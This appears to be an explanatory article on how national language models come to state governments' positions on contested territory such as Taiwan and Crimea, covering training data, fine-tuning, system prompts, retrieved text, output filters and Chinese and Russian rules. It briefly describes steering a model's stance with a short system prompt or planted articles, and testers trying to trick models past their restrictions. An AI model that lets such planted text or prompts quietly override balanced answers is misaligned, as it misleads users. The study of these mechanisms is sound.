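# State-mandated sovereignty positions in nationally developed language models

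## Contested territory, the UN Charter and where a model's answers come from

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, give conflicting answers to the question "Is Taiwan part of China?" The answer often matches the official position of the developer's home government on who holds sovereignty over the island. The issue is most serious for national models, which a company or institute develops in one country, usually with state support or for that country's public. It also arises with Tibet, Crimea, Kashmir and other territory that more than one party claims.

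In February 2026, Ko put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 American, French and Chinese models, in both English and Chinese (*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China" and as a province-level region of the People's Republic. When asked "Is Taiwan a country?", the service returned an error message. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed none. However, Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and a model passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty. The scores therefore measure closeness to Taipei's position, and a neutral answer could fail.

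Some American models are blunter. MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Aligned Chatbot DeepSeek Demonstrates Chinese Fealty* (2026), a test by a partisan US campaign group, quotes Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's xAI: "Yes, Taiwan is a country." But a developer's nationality does not determine a model's answer. In 2023, reporters from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked a model from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, whether Taiwan belongs to China. The model answered "yes".

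### Title, control and recognition

A yes-or-no answer to this question conflates several concepts that international lawyers distinguish. Sovereignty is supreme legal authority over a territory, and a state that has it is said to hold title. Effective control means governing a territory, regardless of who holds title to it. Recognition is one state's formal acceptance of another state, a government or a territorial change. Territorial integrity is a state's right not to have its territory taken or divided by force.

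Who controls Taiwan and who holds legal title to it are separate questions. The government of the Republic of China (ROC) retreated to Taipei in 1949 after losing a civil war on the mainland, and has governed Taiwan and several smaller islands ever since. It has its own army and currency and, today, an elected president. The People's Republic of China (PRC) has never governed Taiwan but claims sovereignty over it. Most states recognise the PRC and not the ROC, and the PRC has held China's seat at the United Nations since a 1971 General Assembly resolution. But a state can recognise the PRC as the government of China without accepting its claim to Taiwan. The United States, for example, only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China.

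On paper, the ROC makes the reverse claim, to a mainland it does not govern. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) cites a statute that defines the Taiwan Area as Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen, Matsu and any other area under the government's effective control. The same statute treats the mainland as ROC territory outside that area. A 1992 statement by Taipei's National Unification Council defines "one China" as the ROC, so someone who accepts it can agree that Taiwan is part of China and still reject what Beijing means by that. In 1999, Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party held instead that Taiwan is a sovereign and independent country, that its sovereignty covers only the islands it governs, and that "Republic of China" is its name under the current constitution. A bare "yes" or "no" from a model on whether Taiwan is part of China therefore presupposes a particular meaning of "China".

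### What the Charter provides

Governments that argue over territory usually invoke the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945. In the text that the United Nations publishes, five provisions matter most for such arguments:

- Article 1(2) lists among the UN's purposes friendly relations among nations, with respect for "equal rights and self-determination of peoples".
- Article 2(1) makes the sovereign equality of all members the basis of the organisation.
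- Article 2(4) forbids members, in their dealings with other countries, to use or threaten force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". It also rules out force that conflicts with the UN's purposes in some other way.
- Article 2(7) denies the UN any authority under the Charter to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". Members need not submit such matters to settlement under the Charter either. The rule does not stand in the way of enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace and acts of aggression.
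- Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves, alone or together with others, when a member suffers an armed attack. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the steps needed to keep the peace, and a member that uses it must report to the Council immediately.

None of the five Charter provisions defines a people or a state, and none names the rightful holder of any territory. UN bodies and courts have since applied them to particular disputes. Article 23 still lists the Republic of China as a permanent member of the Security Council, although the PRC now occupies that seat.

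### Who claims what, and who governs

Besides Taiwan, three disputes bear on the national models of China, Russia and India.

The PRC governs Tibet and claims that it has been part of China for many centuries. Many Tibetans reject that claim and point to periods when Tibet ruled itself, as Li (2025) notes in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* for the German broadcaster DW.

Russia has governed Crimea since 2014, when it took the peninsula from Ukraine and declared it Russian. In September 2022 it also declared the Ukrainian regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson to be Russian territory, although its forces did not hold all of that land. Ukraine claims Crimea and the four regions.

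India, Pakistan and China each govern part of Kashmir. India claims all of it, Pakistan rejects India's title and claims the part India governs, and China claims Aksai Chin, the eastern area it holds. Further east, India governs Arunachal Pradesh as a state, while China claims most of it as southern Tibet.

The vocabulary of these claims appears in news articles. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, compared Russian and Ukrainian state media and found that the Russian outlets stress control on the ground, while the Ukrainian ones stress internationally recognised title. In their English articles, the Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and the Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it. A model that learns from such articles learns their wording as well as the facts.

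### Four points of entry

A position can first enter a model through its training text. Developers begin by training the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in two large open collections of such text. State media made up well under one per cent of the English pages, but 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. Whether small shares matter is partly an open question. *State media control influences large language models* reports an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open-weight model (one that anybody can download, run and alter) more positive about China's leaders and political institutions. The experiment did not cover territory.

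To a user, a position that a model picked up from training text looks like any other fluent answer. One sign of it is that the answer may change with the language of the question. Ko asked Bolt, a model from the US chipmaker NVIDIA, whether the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" is true. Bolt gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the sentence was in the Simplified characters of mainland China, 0.06 in the Traditional characters of Taiwan, and 0.03 in English. Comparable statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap. Ko also searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often in Simplified text as in Traditional text. Training text is therefore a likely cause, but the gap could also come from Bolt's later training, in which NVIDIA used material generated with Chinese models.

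Others have seen the pattern elsewhere. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question.

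Later training on approved answers is more deliberate. Once a model can continue text, developers train it on example answers and then reward the kinds of answer they prefer. Models learn to decline requests for bomb-making instructions this way, and the same technique can teach them to give an official position on Taiwan. It can also teach them which views to promote. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes "information guidance", the Chinese state's practice of promoting preferred narratives as well as withholding unwelcome ones, and applies the idea to chatbots.

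The user sees either a refusal or a scripted answer that repeats a government's set phrases instead of addressing the question. In January 2025 Li asked DeepSeek in Chinese for travel tips on Taiwan and received one paragraph that opened with "Taiwan is an inseparable part of China". Set phrases alone do not prove that later training produced them, because a model can pick them up from news text or receive them as an instruction. DeepSeek R1 provides a further sign in the intermediate reasoning it writes out before it answers, where Ko found the sentence "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". That principle is Beijing's doctrine that there is one China and Taiwan belongs to it.

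Either kind of training stores positions in the model's parameters, so every downloaded copy contains them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that responds to mentions of Taiwan. When the researchers artificially amplified this pattern and asked the model what was on its mind, it replied that it was a Chinese AI model and represented the Chinese government. The result shows an association inside the model, but not which stage of training produced it.

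The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before the user's first message. Changing it takes minutes and no retraining, yet it can reverse a model's position. Ko worked with an altered version of a Qwen model that affirmed, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese, that Taiwan is part of the PRC. A four-sentence system prompt moved the model to between +0.93 and +0.97 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). Users normally cannot see the system prompt, but they may notice that the same model takes different positions in two apps.

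When a chatbot looks up web pages while answering, their text reaches the model in much the same way, placed alongside the question. Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles before asking them who owns various disputed territories. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the models had been given, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

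The output filter is software outside the model that blocks or replaces its answers. It is the only point of entry for state positions that users can sometimes see operating. When Li asked DeepSeek in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, it gave a 662-word answer that distinguished Taiwan's de facto independence from its lack of wide recognition. Seconds later, the answer disappeared and was replaced with "Let's talk about something else."

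Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied such blocking in five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They put 80 sensitive questions to each service in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated each version five times. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked only 14. Filters that stop a question before the model receives it were very consistent. Filters that check the finished answer were erratic, and of 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer, only 29 recurred in all five runs. Blocking also varied with language. Qwen's filter stopped two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, yet both usually got a full answer in Chinese. Users can't always recognise a block,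 because Doubao's notice, "Sorry, I can't answer your question", reads like an ordinary refusal by the model. These filters run on the company's servers, so they don't apply when somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

### Mandated, chosen and inherited positions

We can know where a position entered a model without knowing who decided on it. A mandated position is an official position that a model gives because a law, a test or a condition of approval or funding requires it. A chosen position is one that a developer builds in without being ordered to. An inherited position is one that a model learns from its training text or from another model, without anyone deciding on it.

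The same answer can be mandated, inherited or chosen. China tests models before their public release, so when a Chinese model answers that Taiwan belongs to China, a mandate is an obvious possible explanation, but a model trained on mainland text might well give that answer without one. The "yes" from Academia Sinica's model is hard to explain except as inherited, since it contradicted the government that funds the academy. Grok's "Yes, Taiwan is a country" could be chosen or inherited, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

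Taiwan's national model, TAIDE, is harder to classify. The National Science and Technology Council directs its development, partly because researchers worry that training text in Simplified characters brings Chinese political views with it, Taiwan News reports. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), the developers started from Meta's Llama models and added carefully filtered Traditional Chinese text. If TAIDE gives Taipei's position, whether that position is state-mandated depends on whether the council made it a condition of funding or left the choice to the developers.

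## What China's rules require a model to say

A rule on contested territory can place any of three duties on the company behind a model. Under a duty to refuse, the model must decline certain requests, such as one for a speech in favour of Taiwan's independence. Under a duty not to contradict, the model may answer as long as nothing in the answer conflicts with the official position. Under a duty to assert, the model must state the official position, for example that Taiwan is a province of the PRC.

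China's AI rules contain a duty to refuse and a duty not to contradict, but no express duty to assert a position on territory. Their lists of banned content don't mention Taiwan or Tibet. Yet Chinese chatbots assert such positions. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, for instance, found that three followed Beijing's position on territorial claims. The cause could be how the rules combine, how officials apply them, or something outside the rules.

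### The Interim Measures

China's internet regulator and six other central government bodies issued the main regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a Communist Party list of twelve ideals that includes harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. It also bans content "inciting separatism" or "undermining national unity and social stability", both of which bear directly on territory. Its bans on harming the nation's image and on "fake and harmful information" could also apply, since Beijing considers it false to say that Taiwan is a country.

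In effect, these bans forbid a model from contradicting China's territorial claims but don't require it to state them. Calling Taiwan a sovereign state would probably break the bans as Beijing interprets them, but a model can comply by never mentioning Taiwan. The requirement to uphold core socialist values could be read more broadly, but none of the twelve values is a position on territory.

An earlier draft came closer to a duty to assert. The Chinese central government's draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published for comment in April 2023, stated that generated content "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values". The final version applies the obligation to the provision and use of the service rather than to the output itself. The government also dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that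 had produced banned content. It replaced a requirement that content be "true and accurate" with one to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Because the Article 4 change fits this general softening, it is only weak evidence that the government considered a duty to assert and decided against it.

The final Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those that other companies access through an API. News, publishing, film and art may fall under separate state rules. The Measures do not cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public. A Chinese company could therefore train a model only for foreign customers without coming under them. The Measures also have no clause on publishing a model's weights for download. In practice, a company that publishes weights often runs a chatbot in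 China as well, and it has little reason to train two models that give different answers about Taiwan.

Article 9 holds providers responsible for what their models write, as the producers of that content. When they discover illegal content, Article 14 requires them to stop generating it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities. For violations that other laws do not cover, officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Article 20 lets the regulator act against foreign services that don't comply.

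### Filing, and what changed in 2026

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The phrase is broad enough to cover any general-purpose chatbot. A company that offers its own generative AI service completes a national filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company registers with the CAC's local office instead if its application only calls a model that someone else has filed.

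By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. At the end of 2025 the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns against reading these counts of services as numbers of models or companies. Local registrations still matter for territorial claims, because an application that calls a filed model gives that model's answers on Taiwan unless its operator changes them with a system prompt or a filter.

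The CAC's notice still rests on the Interim Measures, and none of the new rules of 2026 adds a duty about territory. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), describes two sets of these rules. The rules on human-like companions took effect in July and do not apply to ordinary question-answering services. The ethics rules, in force since March, require an expert review of models able to steer social consciousness, but a provider whose filing already included an ethics review need not repeat it.

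Enforcement of the rules has changed more than their text. An amended Cybersecurity Law has carried higher penalties since 1 January 2026, according to Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026). In July the CAC reported the first results of a campaign against abuses of AI, saying it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they do not show how many cases concerned territory or even politics. The same bulletin reports that China's planning agency is speeding up work on a national AI law. Some officials have been reluctant to go much further. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a worry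 that heavy regulation would leave China in the second tier.

### The technical standard

A technical document explains how a company can show that its model avoids separatism, which the Interim Measures do not. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version in 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), is a full national standard issued in 2025 by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and has been in force since 1 November 2025.

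The "GB/T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard rather than a mandatory "GB" one, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But its introduction links it to filing, registration and official testing, and the 2024 document, TC260-003, described its contents as requirements that providers "must follow". TC260-003 also required companies to submit an assessment report with their filing, signed by their legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality. Companies could depart from a requirement if they proved that another measure worked as well. The standard is therefore close to binding for a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China. However, its translators at Georgetown University doubt how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

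The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654 include the developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek, alongside universities and state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Because some of the companies under the mandate helped work out its details, the line between mandated and chosen positions is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, has eight entries that largely repeat Article 4 of the Measures, and one of them combines separatism with undermining national unity and social stability. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and the special needs of sensitive services such as medical advice. The list does not define separatism, and providers must write their own procedures for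 recognising each risk. Each company therefore decides for itself whether, for example, reporting that Taiwan has an elected president counts as inciting separatism.

Controls begin with the training data. Before a company collects from a source, which can be a single web domain, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must repeat the check after collection, then filter everything that remains. In the assessment, human reviewers examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass.

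If a developer decides that ordinary references to Taiwan as a country undermine national unity, a Taipei newspaper might well exceed the 5 per cent threshold, and the developer would have to exclude the entire site, including articles unrelated to politics. The remaining text would favour Beijing's terms. A model trained on it would seem to have inherited its position from its training data, although a rule had helped to select that data.

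The standard also provides for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks. Companies can use keywords to filter training text, to screen what users type and to test a model's answers.

### What the pass marks allow

Companies test the model itself with three question banks, which they assemble themselves and update monthly. The largest contains at least 2,000 questions across all 31 risks. It must cover every language the service supports, but the 2,000 is a total for all languages combined. Testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the listed risks. They check one sample by hand and another with keywords or classifying software. The second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third holds at least 500 that it should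 not refuse.

| Bank | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Misses allowed | One topic at its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable | 100 | about 25 in the sample |
| Must refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused | 15 | about 12 in the sample |
| Must answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused | 15 | about 12 in the sample |

The last column follows from the smallest number of questions that each topic needs. The separatism entry requires only 50 questions in the bank of 2,000. A random sample of half the bank will contain about 25 of them:

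1,000 × 50 ÷ 2,000 = 25

The pass mark is 90 per cent, so a model that gives 1,000 answers may fail 100 times. Even if the sample included all 50 questions about separatism, a model could give an unacceptable answer to every one and still pass, provided that it failed no more than 50 of the others.

The must-refuse bank is stricter, but not enough to change this. Only 20 of its 500 questions have to concern separatism, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model may answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and still pass. A model that answered every separatism question would pass most of the time, because only about one sample in twenty would contain the 16 or more needed to fail it on that topic alone.

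A model trained with no attention to politics would still fall short of the pass marks, because the eight political risks must account for at least 400 questions in the large bank. That comes to about 200 in the sample, twice the number of failures allowed. Companies can include far more questions on separatism than required, but those that met only the published minimums would not all need to train their models to give the same answer on Taiwan.

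These numbers also differ in formal status. The 90 per cent mark is one of the main requirements of GB/T 45654, while the bank sizes and the two refusal marks are in an appendix of reference methods. In TC260-003, all the pass marks were firm requirements and the bank sizes were only recommendations.

### Why silence is not enough

The must-answer bank prevents a model from passing by refusing every question, which would score 100 per cent on the first two banks because a refusal contains no banned content. The bank has to include questions on China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as on gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 on each. The main text of the standard sets a broader rule that a model shall refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and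 that "all other questions shall be answered".

For some questions, requiring a model to answer without contradicting the official position comes close to requiring it to assert that position. One example is how many provinces China has. The official figure is 23, which includes Taiwan; without Taiwan it is 22. A refusal counts towards the company's 5 per cent limit on refusals, and answering "22" contradicts the official position. The model could say that the PRC counts 23 provinces but has never governed Taiwan, if the company is confident that officials will accept this. Otherwise the only answer left is "23", which asserts that Taiwan is a province of China even though no AI rule orders the model to say so.

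This effect has limits. The must-answer bank needs only 20 geography questions, so about 12 appear in the sample, and the model may refuse up to 15 of the sampled questions. A model that refused every geography question would probably pass, but one that also refused every question on history and ethnic groups would refuse about 36 and fail. A company can therefore have its model refuse questions on a few subjects, but not on China's territory and peoples in general. It could easily include "Is Taiwan a country?" among the refusals, and Alibaba's service returned an error message when Ko asked that question.

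### Why answers on Taiwan might still be uniform

Officials also run their own tests, which seem to be harder than the published ones. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report that the CAC made companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in a review. Officials asked each model large batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said a CAC team carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed at first without learning clearly why, consulted its peers, adjusted the model by guesswork and passed on the second attempt, months later.

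That account suggests how companies could end up with the same answers without an explicit order. When a firm does not know which answer failed, the cautious course is to copy answers that have already passed elsewhere, and official phrases are the safest to copy. According to the same report, the CAC also limited how many test questions a model could decline, so companies could not have their models refuse every difficult question.

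The CAC also expected question banks much larger than the standard's minimums. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which reported in the same month that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the published figure. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, and both reports predate GB/T 45654. Neither report gives the pass mark in the official tests or the share of questions about territory. A larger bank alone would not change the calculation above, because separatism could still make up 2.5 per cent of it. The calculation would no longer hold if an official failed a model over a single answer on Taiwan, which nothing in the published rules prevents.

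The 90 per cent mark applies only to the assessment. Once the service is open to the public, Article 4 of the Interim Measures allows no margin of error, and a provider who discovers a banned answer must correct the model and report it. Other laws add to the provider's legal risk. China's Criminal Law punishes inciting others to split the state with up to five years in prison, and longer for ringleaders. Few companies would want to risk prosecution, though it is unclear whether a court would ever treat a chatbot's answer as incitement by the company.

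Companies therefore have a reason to remove the errors that the assessment tolerates, and output filters are an easy way to do it. The standard measures the 90 per cent on the model's original output, before any other processing, so a filter cannot help a weak model pass, but it can stop the remaining bad answers from reaching the public. Filtering explains some of what users of Chinese chat services see, but not why a downloaded open-weight model would give Beijing's position. That has to come from the selection of training text, later training on approved answers, or mainland text that would have had the same effect without any rule.

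### Where the official wording comes from

China's AI rules do not state what a model should say about Taiwan or Tibet, so developers have to look in other official texts. The preamble of China's constitution calls Taiwan part of the "sacred territory" of the People's Republic. Article 4 declares all areas of ethnic autonomy, which include the Tibet Autonomous Region, to be inalienable parts of the country.

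The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 is more specific. It writes the One China principle into law, states that China's sovereignty and territorial integrity allow no division, and authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities of peaceful reunification are exhausted. It also makes defending sovereignty and territorial integrity a common obligation of all Chinese people. The law sets out the official position, but it contains no instructions for publishers or software companies, so it does not directly require developers to make their chatbots repeat that position.

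The rules for maps do require specific claims. Most maps for the public need official approval before publication, and mapmakers must show Taiwan as a province of China. The official standard map also places most of Arunachal Pradesh inside China, and India protested when the 2023 edition appeared. A service that draws maps for Chinese users has good reason to follow the map rules, but a written answer about the border is subject only to the general bans on content.

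Longer answers can draw on the government's white papers. It published papers on Taiwan in 1993, 2000 and 2022, and a longer series on Tibet. They contain detailed historical arguments as well as set phrases, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. The state also supplies approved text more directly. A Financial Times report quoted by Language Log mentions a chatbot built on Xi's political philosophy and other official literature that the CAC provided.

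Party policy favours this sort of promotion even where the law does not require it. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, describes information guidance as official policy of the Communist Party, and traces of that policy appear in the AI rules. Article 5 of the Interim Measures encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content, and TC260-003 required providers to check users' messages during every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content. GB/T 45654 dropped that clause from its requirements, but it obliges companies to take technical measures that bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The mainstream view in mainland China is that Taiwan belongs to China, so an official could read this as a reason to expect the model to say so. But the clause concerns factual accuracy, and assessors check only that the company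 has such measures in place.

The published rules leave open whether a model may describe the official position as Beijing's claim and present Taipei's alongside it. Such an answer doesn't incite anyone, but a cautious company could still classify it as undermining national unity. The standard leaves that judgement to the provider, subject to an official test whose criteria the provider may never see. The provider therefore takes a risk if its model attributes the position to Beijing, and almost none if the model repeats the government's wording without attribution.

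## Mandates by reward and by general law in Russia and India

Russia lets companies open chatbots to the public without the political assessment that China requires, but under a 2026 law they will need one to obtain state support and, in some fields, to sell their models at all. India does not assess models and relies instead on general laws about unity, sovereignty and maps, which also apply to newspapers and foreign software companies. Neither approach clearly produces mandated positions in the strict sense.

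### Russia's two statuses

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first AI law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) traces the law to a March 2026 draft that tried to regulate the whole field. Lawyers, businesses and even government-related organisations heavily criticised that draft. Its replacement is a short framework law on "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters.

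The definition also covers foreign models. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Lidings, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples, alongside YandexGPT from the technology company Yandex and GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber. The law bans none of these models. It creates two statuses, "sovereign" and "national", which Russian developers can seek for their models.

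| | "Sovereign" status | "National" status |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company at least half Russian-owned | Company at least half Russian-owned |
| Components | Entirely Russian | Foreign ones allowed under an open licence |
| Data centres | In Russia, with Russian owners | In Russia, with Russian owners |
| Computing power of each cluster (draft rule) | At least 4 exaflops | At least 1 exaflop |
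| Assessment against Russian law and "traditional values" | Yes | Yes |

The government can offer money, property, guarantees and information to developers with either status. These developers may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they hold a lawful copy or the work is openly available, according to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The regional news agency Tatar-inform adds, in *Искусственный, суверенный, свой* (2026), that they may train on data from federal and regional information systems. HotNews.ro's *Rusia va începe testarea modelelor AI pentru respectarea „valorilor tradiționale”*, which relays reporting by the Russian business daily Vedomosti, also mentions access to public procurement.

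The reward could become a requirement, because from 1 March 2027 the government may name cases in which customers must use a model with one of the two statuses. Thotahewage and Tarasenko report that the law's explanatory note points mainly to state information systems, but the list could be longer. *Кабмин определит случаи для использования только суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026), in the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta, mentions critical infrastructure. Systems already running on another model by 1 March 2027 can keep it until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia. Developers without a status would then lose those customers.

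Few companies are likely to qualify. *Власти определились, какие ИИ-модели будут считать национальными* (2026), an article on the technology news site CNews, quotes one industry specialist who expects the ownership criteria to exclude about 90 per cent of Russian companies that make AI products. Another describes the "national" status as a tool for working with state data and large government contracts, and says other businesses can do without it. The large developers can't easily do without it. Kuteynikov and Popovets name Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS as the leaders, and all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. A small company could ignore the statuses and build a specialised model, but Sber would have little choice about applying.

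A model with "national" status can also carry positions from abroad. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of a Qwen model from China's Alibaba, and T-Bank and MTS also built their models on Qwen. Such a model could inherit Beijing's position on Taiwan and still be certified as conforming to Russian values. An assessor checking it against Russian law would have no reason to remove that position, because Moscow officially supports it.

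### An assessment without a procedure

The law leaves the assessment procedure to a government decree, which had not been issued by early December 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development published a draft on 27 November that would take effect on 1 March 2027, according to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей*. No Russian model has therefore passed or failed the assessment, and Russian chatbots' current answers about Crimea can't be the result of one. At most, a developer may be preparing for it. SL Legal notes that the authorities also haven't set penalties for breaking the law.

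Under the draft, a developer tests its own model and sends the results to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with a description of the model's components and training. The institute then puts its own questions to the model, with no limit on their number or content. The model can't receive either status without a positive finding from the institute. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a register. The developer can challenge the institute's finding.

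The independent channel TV Rain reports in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) that the institute would judge answers with test tasks and reference data, partly using other AI models trained to evaluate answers. If the reference data include an approved answer on the status of Crimea, and the evaluator marks down anything else, the assessment would amount to a duty to assert. If the data only list statements that a model must avoid, a refusal or a carefully attributed answer might pass.

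Outsiders may be able to find out which it is, because the draft provides for the institute to publish the test tasks, though no more than once a year. Chinese companies, by contrast, have had to guess why officials failed their models. Publication would also let developers train their models on the institute's questions, so a good result would be weak evidence of how a model answers differently worded ones.

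The design has changed since August, when ministry and industry sources expected several laboratories to share the testing and the ministry to make the final decision, as CNews reported in *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The laboratories would also have tried to trick models into ignoring their internal restrictions. The November draft names a single institute and gives the decision to the commission.

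The cost is unlikely to deter developers who want the benefits. The ministry estimates that 1,490 developers could be affected and that total spending will be 498 million roubles over six years. That averages about 334,000 roubles per developer, or less than 60,000 a year. But the ministry counted every owner of Russian software with signs of AI in an official register, and most of them will never build a foundation model. The real cost per applicant is probably several times higher, though still small for a bank or a telecoms group.

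Presidential Decree No. 809 lists the "traditional values", including patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, historical memory and the unity of the peoples of Russia. None of these is a position on territory, although an assessor could easily treat Crimea as a matter of "historical memory". A lawyer quoted by CNews warns that such subjective criteria invite selective application. A business architect in the same article doubts that anyone can translate the values into technical tasks and thinks developers can agree only on procedure: a standard report, a common set of provocative questions, and a record of which model version the laboratory tested.

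The government defends the assessment by arguing that every model already has values and that those of Russia's models should not come from abroad. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in 2024 that GigaChat and ChatGPT have "different pictures of the world" and different ideas of good and bad, according to Tatar-inform. Putin has argued that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to its users. Models do absorb positions from their training text, but it doesn't follow that the state should choose those positions. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes the law as a means of imposing state ideology and propaganda. Even Tatar-inform, which is friendly to the law, expects a certified model to minimise political risk and leaves open how well it will work in the long run.

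### How Crimea would enter the assessment

No source on the AI law or the draft decree states that the assessment will cover Crimea, but inferring that it would requires only the ordinary meaning of "conformity with Russian law".

Article 65 of the Russian constitution lists the country's regions. Since 2014 the list has included Crimea and the city of Sevastopol, and since October 2022 also Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson. Article 67, as amended in 2020, forbids both actions aimed at giving up Russian territory and calls for such actions. Article 280.1 of the Criminal Code punishes public calls to violate Russia's territorial integrity. A first offence normally brings only an administrative fine, which companies can also receive. A repeat offence within a year can bring up to four years in prison, or five if the call appeared online.

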